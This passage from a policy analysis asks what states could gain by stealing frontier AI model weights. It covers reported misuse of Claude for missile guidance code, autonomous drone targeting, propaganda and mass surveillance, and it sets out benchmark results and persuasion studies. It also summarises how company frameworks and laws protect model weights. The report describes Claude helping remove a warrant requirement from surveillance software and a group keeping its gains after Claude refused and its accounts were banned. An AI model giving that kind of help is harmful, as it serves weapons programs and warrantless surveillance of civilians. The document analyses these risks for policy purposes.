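Engineers of modern weapons write a lot of software, and writing software is what models do best. Anthropic describes six cases in which people used Claude for conventional weapons work, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen.

The Yemeni group was developing a guided rocket, a ballistic missile intended to fly more than 2,000 km, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic version. The New York Times says the context points to the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that controls the north of the country. The group used Claude in place of software engineers. One instance wrote guidance code, another did research and a third reviewed the code. The group test-fired a rocket, which apparently failed, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why.

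This is the best public example of a poor, sanctioned government using a model to make up for missing engineers. It also shows the limits of the help, since the group already had rockets and people who could launch them, and Anthropic has no evidence that it fielded a working weapon. Claude refused or blocked many of the group's requests, and Anthropic eventually banned its accounts. A stolen copy would have removed both the refusals and the risk of a ban. But by the time of the ban, the group had built simulation tools that run without Claude, so it kept part of what it had gained.

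People with ties to larger weapons industries used Claude to save time. Someone probably associated with a Chinese defense manufacturer drafted a proposal of more than 200 pages for an anti-torpedo system and had Claude criticize each version as a hostile reviewer would. A small team in Russia, which Anthropic thinks was freelance, built software meant to let a swarm of attack drones select targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. The team tested the software in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards.

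*Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes tests Anthropic ran to see how quickly these abilities are improving. In one test, a model wrote software to steer a simulated drone into a vehicle using only a camera and basic sensors, and could revise the software after each of 12 flights. Other tests measured how well models can locate people.

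| Test | Best Claude model | Kimi K3, open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| Drone hits on a parked, easily visible vehicle | 80% (Opus 5) | 15% |
| Drone hits on a vehicle moving at road speed | 47% (Opus 5) | 1.6% |
| Drone hits across all nine settings | 20% (Opus 5) | 1.6% |
| Photos located to within 1 km | 23.7% (Mythos Preview) | 16.7% |
| Median error in finding a person's home from a week of posts | 20.1 km (Mythos Preview) | 26.4 km |

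Judging by the drone test, a state would gain a lot from using Opus 5 instead of Kimi K3. It would have little reason to steal a more secret model for this work, because Opus 5 beat both Mythos models and is sold to the public. The state might be able to get access with a false account, although Anthropic has added filters that block weapons work. All the models mostly failed when the vehicle was camouflaged, took evasive action or had decoys around it, as vehicles in a war often do. The tests also took place entirely in simulation, and Anthropic expects materials and manufacturing to remain an important constraint.

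A weapons bureau would need few chips for this work. The stolen model writes the guidance software, and the drone carries only the finished program. Ten engineers might need only a single server, so chip export controls protect even less against this use than against mass hacking.

### Planning and targeting

Military planners collect information about an enemy, decide what to attack and assign forces to do it. Great powers gather more from satellites and intercepted communications than even their large staffs can review. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview analyzed about 37,000 words of simulated social media posts in 11 minutes, while a person would need about two and a half hours just to read them.

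A moderately resourced state has fewer sensors, and a model can't replace a satellite, but it can help the state get more out of public information. Anthropic banned a user linked to Iran who used ship and aircraft signals, commercial satellite imagery and captions on military photographs to build handbooks for targeting US naval forces. The same report describes software that someone in China used Claude to develop over 12 versions. The software ranked an opponent's radars, missile sites and command posts by value and vulnerability, and assigned aircraft to jam them over several days.

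A stolen model would help more with some steps than with others. In the table above, Kimi K3 comes fairly close to the best Claude model at locating photos and people, so a state could do much of this with a free model. None of these tests involved finding a moving unit on a battlefield in near real time. A commander would value that more, and it would also depend on fresh sensor data.

### Open, distilled and licensed models in military use

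Armed forces already use AI models they did not steal. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers at Chinese institutions, including the military's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early version of Meta's open-weight Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing intelligence. In *Artificial Eyes*, Recorded Future judges it very likely that China's military and defense industry have adapted both foreign and domestic models for intelligence work.

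Others have trained smaller models on American outputs. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) reviewed dozens of Chinese papers for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute. In one, members of a military unit that may belong to the Rocket Force distilled OpenAI's GPT-3.5 into smaller models that summarized computer code almost as well. Reuters found a similar pattern in more than 80 papers and patents, according to *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026). It later widened its review to more than 300 documents, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

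A paper shows that researchers tried something, but it doesn't show that soldiers use it. However, Cheung points out that such papers appear one to two years after the work, so they understate what the military can do now. Requests to suppliers are better evidence than papers of what the military wants. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* examined Chinese military requests to deploy models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, iFlytek and other domestic companies.

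The United States buys access to leading closed models. Its armed forces use Maven, Palantir software that helps identify and select targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, which began in February. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, while Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

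Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time, but Claude's role, if any, in the Minab strike is unknown. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November. The 1,000 targets are weak evidence of what a better model adds, because much of Maven's speed may come from its data and other software.

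These cases are good evidence that armed forces want AI and will use foreign models if they can. They are weaker evidence of demand for better models. A military that only needs to summarize code or sort reports can use a small model and would gain little from stealing Mythos. Cheung himself calls the role of distilling Western models in China's AI industry "not decisive". The American purchase of Claude suggests that a military may pay for a leading model even when free ones exist, though an official contract also brings support and updates. A Chinese commander would get neither with a stolen copy, and might worry that its developer had trained hidden behavior into it.

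### States that already have such weapons

A skeptic could accept all this and still think the theft of a model adds little. China, Russia and the United States already have nuclear weapons, missiles and experienced designers. Several states probably have chemical or biological weapons too. These states hold back from using their weapons because they fear retaliation, and a stolen model doesn't reduce that fear. In the formula for added harm, the damage would then be about the same with or without the stolen model.

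This argument is convincing for a great power's nuclear arsenal. Russia could already destroy any city, and a better model would not make doing so any safer for Russia. The argument also works for known chemical weapons held by a state that has made them for decades, but it is weaker in other cases.

It doesn't cover new entrants. The Houthis have no institute of missile designers, and a government starting a secret biological program may have nobody who has worked on one. Such actors would gain the most from each copy of a stolen model but, as with hacking, are less likely to get one.

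Deterrence also fails more often than the argument assumes, particularly when a state thinks it can deny responsibility. Syria's government killed hundreds of people with sarin in 2013, a year after the United States warned it not to use chemical weapons. In 2018 Britain accused Russia of poisoning a former spy in Salisbury with a nerve agent from a family that Soviet chemists secretly developed. British scientists identified the agent within days, but Russia has always denied involvement. A new agent that investigators couldn't recognize or trace would make denial easier and might resist existing treatments. Anthropic doesn't think its 2026 models can replace the experts needed to develop one, so this is mainly a reason to protect later models.

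A stolen copy could also make a weapons program easier to hide. The West learned much of what it knows about the Soviet biological program from two senior scientists who defected, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992. A program that uses a model in place of some specialists has fewer people who could defect. It would still need laboratories and supplies, which leave traces. An open-weight model run privately would offer the same secrecy but would be less capable.

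A stolen model could also help a state update its weapons faster during a war. In the war in Ukraine, both sides keep changing their drones' software as the other side learns to jam them. If a stolen model cuts the time for such a change from six weeks to two, the state that has it gets four extra weeks of working drones before its enemy adapts. Fear of retaliation does not prevent this, because the two sides are already fighting. The advantage lasts until the enemy has a comparable model, and it depends on factories that can build enough drones to use the new software.

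## Using a stolen model for influence campaigns and surveillance

States have long run influence campaigns and surveillance without AI. Free open-weight models can already write fluently and summarize documents in many languages. For these uses, a stolen frontier model would matter only where it does the work much better than a free one.

### How an influence campaign works

In a covert influence campaign, a state tries to change people's views while hiding its role. Its staff write posts and articles, invent personas (fake people or news outlets) to publish them, and try to reach a chosen audience. A model can do most of the writing and much of the work on personas. Reaching an audience is harder, because social media companies delete fake accounts and most users ignore strangers.

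*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla et al., 2025) uses an older theory in which a person must receive a message and then accept it to be persuaded. A better model mainly helps with acceptance. Suppose a campaign targets a million people, 1,000 of them read its posts, and 5 percent of those readers change their minds. A model that doubles that percentage would raise the number of people persuaded from 50 to 100.

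Russia's Internet Research Agency had hundreds of employees around the time of the 2016 US election, so it already had plenty of writers. In a 2023 article in *Nature Communications*, Gregory Eady and colleagues reported that 1 percent of the Twitter users they studied accounted for 70 percent of the exposure to the agency's posts. They found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in opinions or voting.

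Better targeting may not help much either. Argyle (2025) found that neither tailoring a message to the individual nor letting people discuss it with the AI was much more persuasive than a single generic message.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) is the largest comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the political experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100. They then messaged a human or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, without being told which it was, and rated the position again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

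| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones.

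This suggests that a state wouldn't need a frontier model to persuade people, because an open-weight model can also produce long, fact-filled replies in seconds. That remains an inference, since Hackenburg and colleagues did not test a Chinese open-weight model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from American companies in experiments with 19,145 participants. The models outperformed standard campaign advertisements, but they differed in persuasiveness, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least.

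The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. In a separate experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

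### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to secret manipulation. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

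Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a finer attitude scale, the open conversation had about ten times the effect (0.36 standard deviations against 0.034). One likely reason is that people seldom discuss a particular economic policy with a chatbot, whereas the open conversation was only about that policy.

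A state would therefore gain little by trying to shift opinion covertly through a chatbot. Stealing a model would not be enough to make the attempt, because the state would still need to attract millions of users to its own service.

Most covert campaigns instead hide who is paying for them. A fake persona can still argue openly, so the 21-point result may apply to it too. The difficulty is getting people to take part. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports a warning from David Rand, a researcher on AI persuasion, that chatbots can persuade only people who engage with them. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants to do so.

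With an effect of 1 percentage point, changing 10,000 minds would take a million people using the hidden persuader for eight weeks. With an effect of 21 points, it would take about 48,000 open conversations. If the AI wrote 1,800 words in each, about as many as in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, all that writing would cost less than $600 at the 2024 price that RAND quoted. The hard part is finding 48,000 strangers who will discuss politics for a quarter of an hour, which a stolen model can't do.

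### What AI-assisted state campaigns have achieved

Anthropic describes nine influence operations that used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. It linked four of them to governments or state media. It rated most of the nine on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One (content confined to one community on one platform) to Category Six.

| Sponsor | What Claude did | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Russia, in the Central African Republic | Wrote scripts and posts for a radio station, and contracts for its staff | Category Four: daily broadcasts, repeated by local news outlets |
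| Russian state media | Wrote articles and broadcast text for Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT | Not rated; one matching Telegram post had about 2,000 views |
| Three Iranian propaganda institutions | Planned campaigns, built personas and wrote in six languages | Category Three: several platforms |
| United Arab Emirates | Wrote briefings, target profiles and testimony for the UN, supported by about 300 fake accounts | Category Three: several platforms |

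The Russian radio operation reached the most people because it already had a station, which the Wagner mercenary group had set up in 2017. Claude saved the operation labor but did not create its audience. A French advertising agency without a broadcaster published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, and most drew little response from real readers.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes similar activity, including influence attempts potentially linked to Russia and Iran. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February, describes a much larger Chinese effort. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that a user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, which it refused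 to do. MLex's *OpenAI says it disrupted AI use in Chinese operation against Japanese PM* (2026) adds that the wider effort ran thousands of fake accounts, partly to report dissidents' accounts to social media companies.

Later cases were similar. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two groups of accounts, likely from China. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who criticized the United States. They also used ChatGPT to write code that automated their logins. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reported accounts promoting a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers as moving toward industrial-scale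 use of generative models, but more posts do not guarantee a larger audience.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI measured whether these campaigns changed anyone's mind. Anthropic can see a campaign's drafts but not what happens to them after publication, and view counts don't show what readers believe. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) concludes that the results of persuasion studies have not carried over to the real world. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) argues more cautiously that real influence may be harder to achieve. That caution seems right, because the public record consists mostly of campaigns that were caught, and a successful one might stay hidden.

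Safeguards make some difference to propaganda, but a state can avoid them without stealing a model. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had models discuss conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans. Several leading models could either strengthen or weaken people's belief in a theory, while GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote one. A state has little reason to steal the model that refuses when others comply. Campaigns can switch between models, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that the Chinese operator used more than one.

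### Surveillance and stolen files

A surveillance agency collects far more messages, posts and documents than its analysts can read, so the analysts' time limits what it learns. The same is true of a spy agency that has stolen a large number of files.

The Russian espionage group that Anthropic caught used AI to extract and organize hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. If only one gigabyte of a theft that size is plain text, it contains about 170 million words. An analyst reading 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, would need about six years to read it. At the speed Mythos Preview reached in Anthropic's test with simulated social media posts, one copy of the model would take 35 days, and 35 copies would take one day.

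States already use models this way:

- A Chinese unit that gathers intelligence on religious groups once had many teams of analysts. It shrank to a single office that produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant.
- Someone working for Chinese interests, who knew no Arabic, used Claude to try to recruit informants in Syria who could report on Uyghur fighters. Claude drafted messages in the local dialect and translated the replies as they arrived.
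- An Iranian unit analyzed 155,216 tweets with Claude and selected 39 opposition accounts to monitor.

Anthropic doesn't say how accurate these investigations were or what happened to most of the people named in them. It also chose its most notable cases, so they show what states have tried but not how common the practice is.

Much of this material came from public posts or chat groups. A careful intelligence service would not enter stolen cabinet papers or intercepted calls into a foreign company's model. Some users were less careful, including a Chinese police unit that used Claude to query a government surveillance database.

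A consultant used Claude to design and program Lakana 360, a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of Mali's mobile networks. It uses models that run on local machines to write intelligence dossiers on phone users, so Mali's intelligence service kept its data in the country. Anthropic banned the consultant, which ended Claude's help with the software but did not affect the installed platform.

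Lakana 360 is good evidence that a state can get private analysis without stealing a frontier model. It also suggests that the stronger model was more useful for building the system than for running it. But a state needs that engineering help for a limited time and can often get it through a false account. In this case, Claude helped remove a warrant requirement from the software.

### Where a better model would help

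No public test compares how well open and closed models sift through stolen files. The closest evidence is Anthropic's test of identifying where photos were taken, in which Mythos Preview scored seven percentage points higher than Kimi K3. At that rate, a state trying to find dissidents from 10,000 similar photos would correctly locate about 700 more of them with Mythos Preview.

A more accurate model could also save analysts' time. Suppose a state screens a million people to find 1,000 real opponents. A model that wrongly flags 1 percent of the others produces almost 10,000 false leads, while one that wrongly flags 0.1 percent produces about 1,000. A spy agency with few investigators would value the improvement, but a police force willing to detain people on weak evidence may not care, and could do great harm with a less accurate model.

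Mass surveillance is also cheaper with smaller models. Writing a 750-word dossier every day on each of 25 million SIM cards would take about 290,000 tokens a second. A trillion-parameter model would need between 290 and 12,000 H100-equivalents to do this, based on Epoch AI's estimates, not counting most of the text the model has to read. A state like Mali would do better to run a small model on the whole population and save a large one for a few important targets.

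For influence campaigns, a stolen frontier model probably adds little over an open-weight one. In the formula for added harm, *S* and *B* are close because both models can write more than the campaign can get people to read. A better model might run hundreds of personas for months with less supervision, but nobody has shown that this would bring the campaign a larger audience. A stolen model probably also adds little to routine monitoring of public posts.

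A stolen model would probably help most with secret files in which a single correct connection, such as a clue to a spy's identity, is very valuable. In 2015, the US government disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people, and American officials blamed China. Such records describe people's relatives, foreign contacts and debts. Ordinary database software can match the names, but a model can also read the written answers and compare them with letters or reports stolen elsewhere. An intelligence service that already holds such records could use a stolen model on them immediately, and patching the hacked systems would not prevent this.

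## What company policies and laws say about theft by states

Companies that promise to protect their model weights rarely say which of the three goals they are pursuing. The best clues are whose harmful acts they describe and which thieves they plan to keep out. By that test, most company policies are about criminals, terrorists and amateurs. They mention states in a few places, usually in connection with weapons programs or AI research and almost never with hacking.

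### Anthropic's policies of 2024 and 2025

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy links a model's abilities to numbered sets of protections called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which don't correspond to RAND's security levels. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), notes that Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time.

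The versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force from October 2024 to February 2026 required ASL-3 protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic wanted ASL-3 security to stop activist hackers, criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary employees, and state hackers who attack many organizations indiscriminately. The standard did not cover state programs that specifically target Anthropic, for example with new attack methods or recruited insiders, or the roughly ten non-state groups with comparable resources.

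Anthropic left them out on the ground that the model "would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm". In the formula for added harm, this means *S* − *B* is close to zero for any state strong enough to steal the model. If that is true, the exclusion makes sense.

Whether it was true depended on further testing. Anthropic planned to compare each ASL-3 model with the next thresholds up, which concerned weapons programs and AI research. It put hacking under "ongoing assessment" and described the abilities it was watching for, such as finding new chains of zero-days and running large, hard-to-detect intrusions, but it set no level of hacking ability that would trigger better security. A model could therefore have been very useful to a state's hackers and still have passed every test that justified leaving states out.

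Anthropic added the threshold for state weapons programs in version 2.1 of its policy, which took effect on 31 March 2025. It covered models that could "substantially uplift" the work of "moderately resourced state programs" with expert teams. A model would meet the threshold if it let a team with the skills of new PhD biologists perform about as well as a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. This threshold served the goal of preventing state weaponization more directly than any other in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic expected it to require a higher standard, ASL-4, but left the details to a later update.

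Another threshold in the same version covered models that dramatically speed up AI research. It required at least ASL-4 security, which Anthropic described as protection against theft by "state-level adversaries". Anthropic said it worried that AI might advance faster than anyone could assess the risks. Keeping such a model from states would also keep a rival from gaining a lead, although Anthropic did not give that as its reason.

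In May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy narrowed the protection against insiders. ASL-3 stopped requiring protection against theft by any employee who has access to the systems that process weights, or who can request it, whether or not a state has recruited them. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat it had in mind involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a widely shared trick for evading the safeguards was more likely to cause that than a theft was. This reasoning works for amateurs, who are dangerous because there are so many of them, but a state needs only one copy, and one recruited engineer might be enough to get it.

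The ASL-3 measures were still substantial, and Anthropic expected them to require roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees to work on security or related tasks. Anthropic (2026), a running log of changes to the policy, lists plans from October 2024 to give staff only temporary access to the weights, and only with a stated reason and a colleague's approval. Anthropic also planned to plant fake weights as bait for intruders. Such measures make theft harder for anyone, including a state, though Anthropic did not promise that they would stop a state.

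### Anthropic's current thresholds, row by row

In February 2026, Anthropic completely rewrote the policy as version 3.0, which it calls a voluntary framework (Anthropic, 2026). The company now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

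Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has four rows. One of them is about AI systems that might sabotage their developers and involves no outside thief. The other three deal with theft:

| Ability of the model | Who must not gain from a theft | Security recommended to the industry | What Anthropic plans for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and "relatively small teams" | Precautions against opportunistic theft | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections |
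| Replaces the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons | "Even well-resourced and -staffed threat actors" | Roughly SL4 | At least ASL-3 protections, applied to more uses; advice to policymakers on early detection |
| Automates or dramatically speeds up the research of large expert teams | Any users, "including those backed by top-tier states" | Roughly SL4 | Ambitious security research; logging and AI analysis of all critical development work |

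The row on known weapons is about non-state misuse. The row on new weapons could cover a state program, since Anthropic describes a well-funded team and recommends the level of security that RAND designed to stop intelligence services. But that row doesn't name a state, and a rich terrorist group would fit the description just as well.

The row on automated research is the only one that names states. In it, Anthropic is concerned about research that could threaten international security or quickly upset the global balance of power, and its examples are "energy, robotics, weapons development, and AI itself". This row serves the goal of preventing state weaponization, because a state could use a stolen model of this kind to design weapons. It also helps to deny a rival a lead, because the same model could speed up the rival's AI research.

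Anthropic says security should match the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime, and that those who are bound by one "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights". This exception suggests that Anthropic cares more about preventing catastrophic harm than about preserving its country's lead, since a rival that follows safety rules could still use stolen weights to catch up.

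Anthropic tests for much less than this row describes. It currently evaluates only AI research, because models are strongest there and progress is easier to assess. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also crosses the threshold if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation, and the trend points to further acceleration. A model that automated missile design but did not meet either condition for AI research would not cross the threshold.

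Anthropic's table has no row for hacking. Its earlier policies listed hacking as an ability to watch, but Anthropic dropped it from the table as its models became much better at it. This may be partly because the policy covers only risks such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Disabling several countries' power grids might qualify, but stealing a foreign ministry's mail would not.

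SL4 is a recommendation in both rows where it appears. It comes closer to a promise if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the automated research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to match it. Anthropic then commits to delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If competitors have strong safety measures, Anthropic commits to match those measures. Neither commitment applies to a model that is dangerous only because it can hack.

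Anthropic promises research projects on security against "the world's best-resourced attackers", a more ambitious goal than SL4, and reported in April 2026 that it had launched them. They may eventually produce the hardware and methods needed to protect against states, but they don't commit Anthropic to reaching any security level by a particular date.

### OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. It also describes the harm behind each threshold. For High in biology and chemistry, the harm is terrorism by "non-state actors". For Critical in hacking, it is a catastrophe caused by "unilateral actors, hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI infrastructure", a description that could fit a state, a gang or a lone hacker.

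OpenAI tracks only harms that involve thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The NotPetya attack, which caused more than $10 billion in damage, would have fallen far short, as would almost all espionage. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to repair, and it must be something people could not have caused at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021. Much of what an intelligence service would do with a stolen model, such as reading more mail or keeping access to more networks, fails at least one of these conditions.

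OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires security controls for any model at the High level, including encryption, strict limits on who can access a model, approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure, and regular tests by hired attackers. OpenAI says these controls protect against "external and internal adversaries" but doesn't name any class of attacker. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, asked the company to say which attackers it plans to withstand and which it doesn't, as Anthropic had done.

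The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach that level in hacking, so it was the first test of this rule.

### OpenAI's protections for Astra

OpenAI announced its protections for Astra's weights in stages:

- On 7 August 2026, OpenAI promised "enhanced model weight protections and encryption", along with restricted network access and more monitoring. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.
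- On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described stronger barriers between research systems and the internet. OpenAI had also cut back permanent access rights and designed its controls so that one compromised program could not by itself open the way to other internal networks.
- On 3 September, OpenAI listed encryption and tighter access controls for Astra's checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights. It also listed limits on data leaving its systems, a program against insider threats, and dedicated tools to detect and stop attempts to copy weights out.

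These measures would make theft harder for an intelligence service, but OpenAI has not said that they would stop one. They also appear to be largely a response to the Hugging Face break-in in July, and many of the new barriers are meant to keep a model from escaping. Some of these, such as limits on outgoing data, also hinder thieves. But a barrier around a model's test environment does little against an engineer who already has permission to handle the weights.

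On 1 September, OpenAI named two ways a model like Astra could cause severe cyber harm. Malicious people could use the model, or the model could take harmful actions that nobody authorized. OpenAI did not list theft. A thief is a malicious user, but OpenAI's main defenses against such users, such as refusals and account bans, do little once someone has stolen the weights.

The system card for Astra comes closer to the subject. Its section on biological and chemical weapons lists "state programs" among the actors OpenAI considered, along with lone attackers, non-state groups and insiders. However, OpenAI expected people seeking such weapons to probe the model persistently through its products. For hacking, it considered "well-resourced actors" as well as smaller operations. Its worst-case scenarios were a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure,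 and a breach of international financial systems costing billions of dollars. States have done versions of all of these, so safeguards designed for them are relevant to state weaponization, though OpenAI does not use the term.

OpenAI also restricts access to Astra's advanced hacking abilities for "high-risk entities and in high-risk jurisdictions". This shows that it has considered the risk of hostile governments becoming customers. Its published security measures for the weights don't distinguish between attackers in this way.

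Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. OpenAI said the new version would combine monitoring, alignment and security safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, is organized around containing models during research, monitoring them inside the company and protecting public products against misuse and misalignment, and it has no separate heading for theft by outsiders.

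### Influence campaigns in OpenAI's documents

OpenAI's original framework had a threshold for persuasion. At its Critical level, a model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. OpenAI dropped the category in 2025 because persuasion did not fit its new definition of severe harm. Zvi Mowshowitz disputes this reason in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets European and Californian rules, lists "harmful manipulation" as a risk, including influence operations and election interference. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and has set no levels for it. The company thinks monitoring after release works better than testing a model beforehand, but such monitoring doesn't cover campaigns run on stolen weights.

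The same document defines three tiers for hacking. The middle tier covers models that give "substantial capability uplift to small organizations", which suggests misuse by non-state actors. The top tier repeats the Critical threshold and does not specify an attacker.

### Google DeepMind's recommended levels

Google DeepMind ties security directly to RAND's scale. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends a level for each dangerous ability:

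| Ability of the model | Recommended security |
|---|---|
| Helping people with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | SL2 |
| Helping people carry out high-impact cyberattacks | SL2 |
| Manipulating people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations | SL2 |
| Speeding up AI development well beyond its historical rate | SL3 |
| Fully automating the work of a team of AI researchers | SL4 |

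For weapons, Google DeepMind reasons that people with limited resources are unlikely to be able to steal a well-protected model. This makes sense for preventing non-state misuse, because the people of concern have few resources for theft. The argument doesn't cover a state that steals the model for its own weapons program. RAND designed SL2 for attackers with at most a thousandth of the budget it assumes for a standard state operation.

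Only a model that can automate AI research gets protection designed to stop intelligence services. Google DeepMind worries that someone who stole such a model could use it to build even more powerful ones before society has time to adapt. Of the three goals, this is closest to denying a rival a lead, although the concern isn't limited to any one rival.

Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind treats security as a problem for the whole field. It argues that one company's precautions are worth much less if others don't take similar ones, and says its own adoption of the framework may depend on what other developers do.

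### The European Union's security goal

According to GovAI, company frameworks served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains what that means. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed.

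The Code requires each signatory to define a "security goal" that specifies the attackers its measures are meant to stop. These must include "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". The Code does not name states, so they count only if the developer expects them to attack. The developer must also consider its models' current and expected capabilities. A company with a model like Astra would find it hard to argue that no intelligence service wants the model.

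A March 2025 draft of the Code set the minimum at RAND's SL3, which is meant to stop well-resourced non-state attackers. The final Code sets no minimum on that scale, which gives companies more freedom and makes their goals harder to compare.

The weight protections in OpenAI's document closely follow the headings of the Code's security appendix. They include encryption, detailed logs, and a requirement that several people approve access. The document does not include a security goal that specifies types of outside attacker. However, it is a public summary, and the Code allows companies to leave out sensitive details, so OpenAI may have set such a goal in the full version it shares with regulators.

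The Code also has a rule similar to the comparison with the best alternative. It exempts a developer from the security commitment for any model less capable than one anyone can download. This is sensible for general-purpose models, but if regulators compare overall capability, it could wrongly exempt a specialized model that is weak overall but excellent at finding software flaws.

Signatories must report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights, within five days of learning of them, even without evidence that the thief has used the weights. This matters for state theft, which can stay secret for years.

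### American laws and bills

The clearest official statement of the concern about state weaponization is in the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule the U.S. Commerce Department published in January 2025 that never took full effect. Besides limiting chip sales, it would have required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The department's concerns included the use of such models for military planning, offensive cyber operations, weapons of mass destruction and mass surveillance. The rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one.

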